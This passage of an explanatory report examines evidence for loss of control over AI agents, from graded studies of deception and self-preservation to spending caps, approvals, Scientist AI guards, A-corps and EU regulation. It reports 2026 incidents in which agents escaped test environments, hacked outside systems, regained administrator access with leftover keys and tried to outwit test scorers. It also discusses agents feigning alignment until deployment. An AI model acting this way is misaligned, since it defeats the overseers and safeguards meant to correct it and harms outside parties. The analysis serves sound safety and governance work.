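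Each study received a mark of "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each kind. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, the evidence was weak if most marks were "caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". The direction of the result then determined whether the rating was "plausible" or "implausible". A study of several properties received separate marks for each property.

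| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
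| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is not a probability. A behaviour that occurs once in a million runs could be graded highly plausible if a careful study demonstrated it, and one that is common in real use would still be graded weakly plausible if every experiment on it were artificial. The grade also doesn't combine the eight properties into an overall risk, because nobody has a validated model of how they interact.

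The selection favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results, but no property received more than a weak verdict in favour. However, the systems date from mid-2025 at the latest, and the verdict on situational awareness has held up poorly. Situational awareness covers a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, and part of the case against finding it in these systems was that a model may recognise a public benchmark only from memory. That hardly matters to anyone relying on a test, because an agent that remembers the benchmark can change its behaviour just as well as one that infers from other clues that it is being tested.

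Uuk and colleagues also suspect that there is a limit to how strong the evidence can get. A study of the most dangerous properties would need to give an agent a realistic chance to do great harm to have high external validity, and no responsible researcher would run such a study.

### When a test is either unsafe or uninformative

This limit is central to an argument by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). The argument concerns long-term planning agents, which are designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. If people might withhold the reward that such an agent is trying to maximise, the agent has an incentive to remove them from the loop when it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues expect tests of a sufficiently capable planner to miss this tendency. In its own *Regulating Advanced Artificial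 Agents* (2024), CHAI, the Berkeley institute where Cohen was a research fellow, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would escape control without giving it the opportunity.

| | The chance to escape is fake | The chance to escape is real |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot tell | Testers safely learn what it would do | Testers learn what it would do, but it may escape |
| The agent can tell | It can behave well until someone deploys it | It may escape, or wait for a better chance |

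Only the top left cell is both safe and informative, and it requires testers to deceive the agent. Cohen accepts in a Center for AI Policy podcast that the deception will work for a while. But once an agent recognises it, the agent has a reason to pretend to be aligned to get deployed. Years of successful tests on earlier agents would then provide no evidence about this one. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable planners of this kind.

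The argument is weaker if the agent can't reliably recognise tests. Suppose an agent hides its intentions in every test it recognises but mistakes 1% of tests for real use. If its mistakes are independent, 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent if the tests share a telltale sign. Even a very long series of tests would not expose an agent that holds back until it has an opportunity no tester would dare to create. The dilemma therefore applies most strongly to agents that plan far ahead and reserve their worst behaviour for the highest stakes. Nobody has shown that today's models do this.

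The incidents of 2026 show that tests can already be unsafe with agents far weaker than the ones Cohen and colleagues had in mind, since the exercises at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reached real systems. They also show that such tests can be informative, because the agents' misbehaviour was visible in the records. Many of the agents may have misbehaved because they thought the consequences were not real, which is the opposite of pretending to be aligned. OpenAI's agents came closer to the behaviour that Cohen fears, because they knew they were in a test and tried to outwit its scorer.

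The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### What would count as evidence of safety

A useful safety claim would specify the failure, the highest rate the operator can accept, and the model, harness, safeguards and kind of work it covers. Testers could then report the number of independent scenarios as well as the number of runs. They could estimate how many failures reviewers miss by planting known failures in the records and counting how many the reviewers find.

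To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers could run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. If the model behaves the same either way, there is more reason to trust its other results, although a model that recognises both versions as tests would also pass. A comparison with real use is harder for a model to fool. Developers could publish the failure rate that their tests predict before they release a product, then compare it with the failure rate in use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between predicted and actual rates.

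Real use also produces observations much faster than a laboratory. At a million tasks a day, three days without a failure would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at one in a million, if the tasks are independent and monitors catch every failure. This is a reasonable way to learn about mistakes that people can undo, especially if the operator starts with few users and gives the agent little access.

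Reviewing runs is no way to learn about a failure that must not happen even once. To show with 95% confidence that a product handling a million tasks a day will average at most one such failure a year, testers would need about 1.1 billion independent runs without a failure. That is nearly 8,000 times as many runs as Anthropic reviewed.

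## Keeping agents controllable by limiting their goals and access

An agent whose only money is $200 on a prepaid card cannot make a ruinous purchase, whatever it is inclined to do. No practical number of test runs can show that an agent without such a limit will never make one. Limits of this kind also make the agent less useful, and they do not prevent other kinds of failure.

### A purchasing agent on a budget

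Under the security principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend this principle for AI, along with other controls that engineers already use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for it with a shopping agent that has access to a bank account to make buying easy, and so can also empty the account.

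Suppose the office manager now wants the agent to buy the printer paper as well as find it. The manager might set these limits (the figures are only illustrative):

| Limit | Setting | Cost | Failure left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Three approved shops; no email, shell or shared folder | The agent misses a cheaper fourth shop | Misuse of an approved shop's website |
| Spending cap | A prepaid card that allows $60 an order and $200 a month | A person has to place large orders | Several wrong orders below the cap |
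| Expiring credential | The card number works for 30 minutes after the manager starts a task | Slow tasks fail and have to restart | Anything the agent does within 30 minutes |
| Reversible actions | Only goods that the shop takes back | No clearance offers without approval | Return postage, and paper that arrives late |
| Approval | A person confirms any order that is final or takes the day's total above $40 | The manager's time | A manager who approves without reading |
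| Circuit breaker | The card locks after three orders in a day | Interruptions on busy days | The first three orders |

The agent finds a box for $34 that will arrive by Friday and buys it without asking for approval. If it tries to buy two boxes for $68, the card company declines the payment. A clearance box costs only $25 but can't be returned, so the harness pauses the order for the manager's approval. If the approval software is down, no order goes through. The approval threshold applies to the day's total because a per-order threshold would let the agent buy two $34 boxes separately without approval.

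These settings put a ceiling on what the agent can waste each month without approval:

largest unapproved loss = min(monthly cap, daily threshold × days until someone notices)

The agent can spend at most $80 if the manager checks the statement after two days, or $200 if nobody checks. These limits hold even if the agent loses or ignores its instructions, because the card company and the harness enforce them. But fifty agents with a card each could spend $10,000 a month, so an operator with many agents also needs a cap on the account they share.

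Requiring approval for every order would be safer only if the manager read each request. At two minutes each, reviewing 100 orders a month would take more than three hours, whereas reviewing five unusual ones would take ten minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a system requires approval for every action, either the person will approve requests without reading them or the system will lose out to a less safe competitor. The 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code suggests that approval without reading is a real danger.

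Short-lived credentials also limit what one agent can leave for another. In July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access using leftover keys, which might have been useless if they had expired within the hour.

Spending limits protect outsiders much less. The agent that removed a stranger from a fitness-class waiting list spent nothing, and a fault in the gym's software allowed the removal. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that a single organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, with no common authority. In each successive setting, the operator can apply fewer of the necessary controls. The office manager can't repair the gym's booking system, but the gym can require customers to log in before they cancel a place.

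Least privilege can also make an agent's judgement worse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model would need extensive access to a user's personal information to judge the user's intentions well. An agent that can't read the office calendar won't know that the office is closed on Friday.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues grade agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program just prints the model's answer. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the fifth and highest level, the model writes and runs new code. They call only agents at this level fully autonomous, and argue that nobody should develop them.

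Their main reason is that developers of agents at the first four levels write all the code the agent can use, so they can leave out, for example, any function for contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can add that function itself. The purchasing agent is at the fourth level, and giving it a shell would move it to the fifth.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the benefits and risks of AI agents by collecting claims from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and sorting them under 14 values. They found that risks to privacy, safety and security grew with autonomy. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

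The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that more autonomous agents can offer more help, unless semi-autonomous agents already provide most of that help. The analysis relies on examples and reasoning, not accident rates. It supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy well, but gives weaker support for a ban that starts exactly at the fifth level.

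Supporters of full autonomy argue that complete agents could help people understand human intelligence and compensate for human error. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, would help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) discuss a moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. They object that its author does not specify whose laws the weapons should obey or how anyone would verify their reliability. The moral case assumes reliable weapons, so the objection doesn't refute it, but no one can act on the case until those questions are answered.

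The two papers oppose different things. For Adewumi and colleagues, a fully autonomous system develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* states that no fully autonomous agents are yet in operation. Mitchell and colleagues oppose agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Without that qualifier, their proposed ban would cover the many coding agents that already write and run programs. Under their definition, an agent that runs its code in a sandbox without network access would be acceptable, so the ban would amount to a demand for enforced access limits.

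### Prediction without goals

Corrigible design aims for an agent that lets people correct its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system without goals that would explain observations and estimate probabilities. If asked about the printer paper, it might estimate an 85% chance of delivery by Friday, but it would have no preference about whether the paper arrived.

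The proposal for Scientist AI is based on the argument that dangerous agency requires intelligence, ways to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others, so removing any one of these should prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would have no preferences and very few ways to act, because it could only output probabilities. Its world model would generate theories about what caused the observed data, and its inference machine would use those theories to calculate how probable an answer is.

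Language models are a poor basis for such a system because they learn to imitate people with goals and are then often rewarded for results. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a training method meant to avoid both problems. It would first convert most texts into records of who claimed what. A shop's boast about its prices would be recorded as the shop's claim, and a plea not to be switched off would become evidence about its writer. Training would then fit the predictor to this fixed data and never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

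They prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, predictors differ at random. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar training error, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers are small but does not measure them. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, which should be rare, and nothing in the training would reward that. The bound does not cover honest mistakes or misuse. The paper also specifies what the conversion of texts must achieve but does not give a finished method.

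The predictor could also supervise agents. In *AI Safety* (2026), its estimates help to decide whether an agent's action goes ahead, needs a person's approval or is withheld. Bengio and colleagues block an output if it raises the odds of harm too much compared with doing nothing:

ln(odds of harm if the system acts) − ln(odds of harm if it abstains) > α

Suppose an order has a 2% chance of causing some harm that would otherwise have a 0.5% chance. The difference in log-odds is 1.4, so the guard blocks the order if α is 1. With the same α, it would allow an action that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 70%, because that difference is only 0.85. A guard that used only this rule could let through large increases in risk when the situation was already dangerous.

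*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such a guard cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful system. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues requires the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which could be expensive. In the long term, it also calls for training a new kind of model from scratch, but in the short term it would adapt an existing model as a guard, with weaker assurances.

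They concede that a user could turn the predictor into an agent. The user's software could query the predictor for what a skilled buyer would do next to get the paper by Friday, carry out that step, and include the result in its next query. This is the usual agent loop, with the predictor in place of a language model. The system as a whole has the user's goal, even though the predictor has none. If a skilled buyer would search the shared folder for a password, an accurate prediction will include that step.

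*From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and counts any question-answering system that interacts with a lasting world as an agent, because its answers are actions. The disagreement is partly about what "agent" means. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid answers being selected for their effects on the world, but an answer can have effects without being selected for them. Their design addresses unintended goals that arise in training. They propose that another copy of the predictor check questions and answers to guard against goals that users add, and they accept that laws and treaties would be needed too.

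### Making an agent's assets answer for its acts

If an agent harms someone, a court needs to know whose agent it was. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law will also need to tell agents apart, so that a penalty affects the one that did the harm. This is difficult because agents can copy themselves, split up and merge.

They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate to have legal force. In the office example, an A-corp would own the $200, and its managing agent would give the purchasing agent a certificate for orders of up to $60. A shop with a complaint could trace the order to the A-corp and its human owner.

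The A-corp proposal relies partly on instrumental convergence, which is usually a reason for worry. Whatever their goals, the AI systems running an A-corp would have a reason to protect its assets, avoid lawsuits, and share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong systems would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like stable agents that respond to legal penalties.

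The deterrent has a limit. An agent that weighs costs and benefits will refrain from a harmful act only if:

q × min(D, W) > G

Here q is the chance that a court orders damages, D is the amount of damages, W is the A-corp's wealth, and G is what the act is worth to the agent. If W is $200 and q is 50%, the expected penalty is at most $100, even for an act that does $50,000 of damage. So the tight budget that protects the office also weakens the deterrent. Lawmakers could require insurance, or make the owner pay when reasonable care would have prevented the harm.

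A-corps would do less to deter agents that act from habit, since a penalty deters only an agent that takes it into account. A-corps are also better suited to governing contracts than to preventing break-ins, because an agent can attack a server without showing a certificate. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough operators to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they also discuss legal mandates.

### Looking for hazards in advance

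Operators can look for weaknesses before they give an agent access. Barrett and colleagues use STPA, a hazard analysis method based on the STAMP accident model. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and look for what could cause them.

In the office, one loss would be overpaying for paper. The manager controls the agent by approving orders, and an approval can be unsafe if it comes too late or is based on wrong information. Suppose the approval screen shows a price of $38 but leaves out a $17 delivery charge. The manager approves the order, and the office pays $55. A search for broken parts would find nothing, because the agent, the screen and the card all worked as designed, so the remedy is to show the full price on the approval screen.

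The method helps people find such gaps but does not estimate how often they will cause harm. Barrett and colleagues have so far worked through only a simple arrangement with one controller. Systems that have several agents, modify themselves or lack a single controller remain for later work. Their framework does not address alignment, and they leave open whether it could apply to superhuman AI.

### Whether ordinary controls are enough

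Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can stay in control of advanced AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain power. Then people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene at the first step, using access limits, audits, monitoring and the other controls described above to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. People who worry about superintelligence often assume that nobody can prevent this step, so they try to align the systems instead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to consist of controlling AI.

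They also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, where companies have less to fear from doing harm because researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, whereas a crash is easy to trace to a car. An agent's purchases are also easy to trace because they leave receipts, but its intrusions may be harder to trace. Hugging Face had already shut out its attackers before anyone knew they belonged to OpenAI.

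The optimistic view depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who work with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think speed is unimportant in most areas, and expect people to handle the exceptions with narrow automated tools. The attack on Hugging Face was an exception where speed mattered. The company used AI to read the log, which fits their approach, but this helped people understand the attack rather than prevent it.

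The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control without alignment is suitable only while AI is close to human ability. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders know which of their own tools they can trust and that attackers have limited resources. An intelligence agency can't make these assumptions, so it also checks whether its staff are spies. The group expects superintelligent AI to require similar precautions. It accepts control as a way to gain time and supports many of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose, including mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

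Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends it "unless and until" there is a break such as AI that improves itself. After the summer's incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) described their view as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The remaining dispute is largely about how long ordinary controls will keep working on AI. An operator with a purchasing agent should adopt those controls whichever side is right.

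### How competition wears limits down

Each of these limits costs time or money, so a company that drops one can gain an advantage over its rivals. Suppose two companies sell purchasing agents and each decides whether to require approvals. The table gives made-up profits, with company A's first:

| | B keeps approvals | B drops approvals |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approvals** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A drops approvals** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

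A and B each earn more by dropping approvals, whatever the other company does. Both therefore drop them and earn 7, although they would have earned 10 if both had kept them. With a fine of 5 for dropping approvals, each would earn more by keeping them, whatever the other did. If regulators caught only one violation in ten, the fine would have to be more than 40 to have the same effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races happen, and cite steamboats, mining and meatpacking. They think a race ends once regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. The AI Futures Project doubts that caution will spread by itself, because the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that this use has mostly bypassed the institutions that would have vetted it. *From AGI to ASI* also identifies economic pressure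 to reduce human oversight as a major driver of autonomy.

Limits can erode even without competition. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, skipped approvals more often than new users did. Competition also doesn't destroy every voluntary limit, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows. Companies may keep a limit when the failure would embarrass them or drive customers away, but they have less reason to when the harm falls on strangers who can't identify the company responsible.

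### Where the rules stand

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a separate risk. Barrett and colleagues quote the code as listing self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes among the possible sources. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

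The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers consider such testing exempt from the law as research. If they are right, the law would cover the products these companies sell but not the tests in which their agents broke into other companies' systems. The argument for applying the law to these tests is that they affected people outside the laboratory who never agreed to take part.

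OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a limit on capability itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested on 30 November that AI companies agree how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

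perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors score lower.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be a serious drawback for controllability, because this training can reward an agent for overstepping its limits. Perplexity also doesn't measure access. Two agents running on the same model have the same score, even if one has a $200 card and the other can use the company's bank account.
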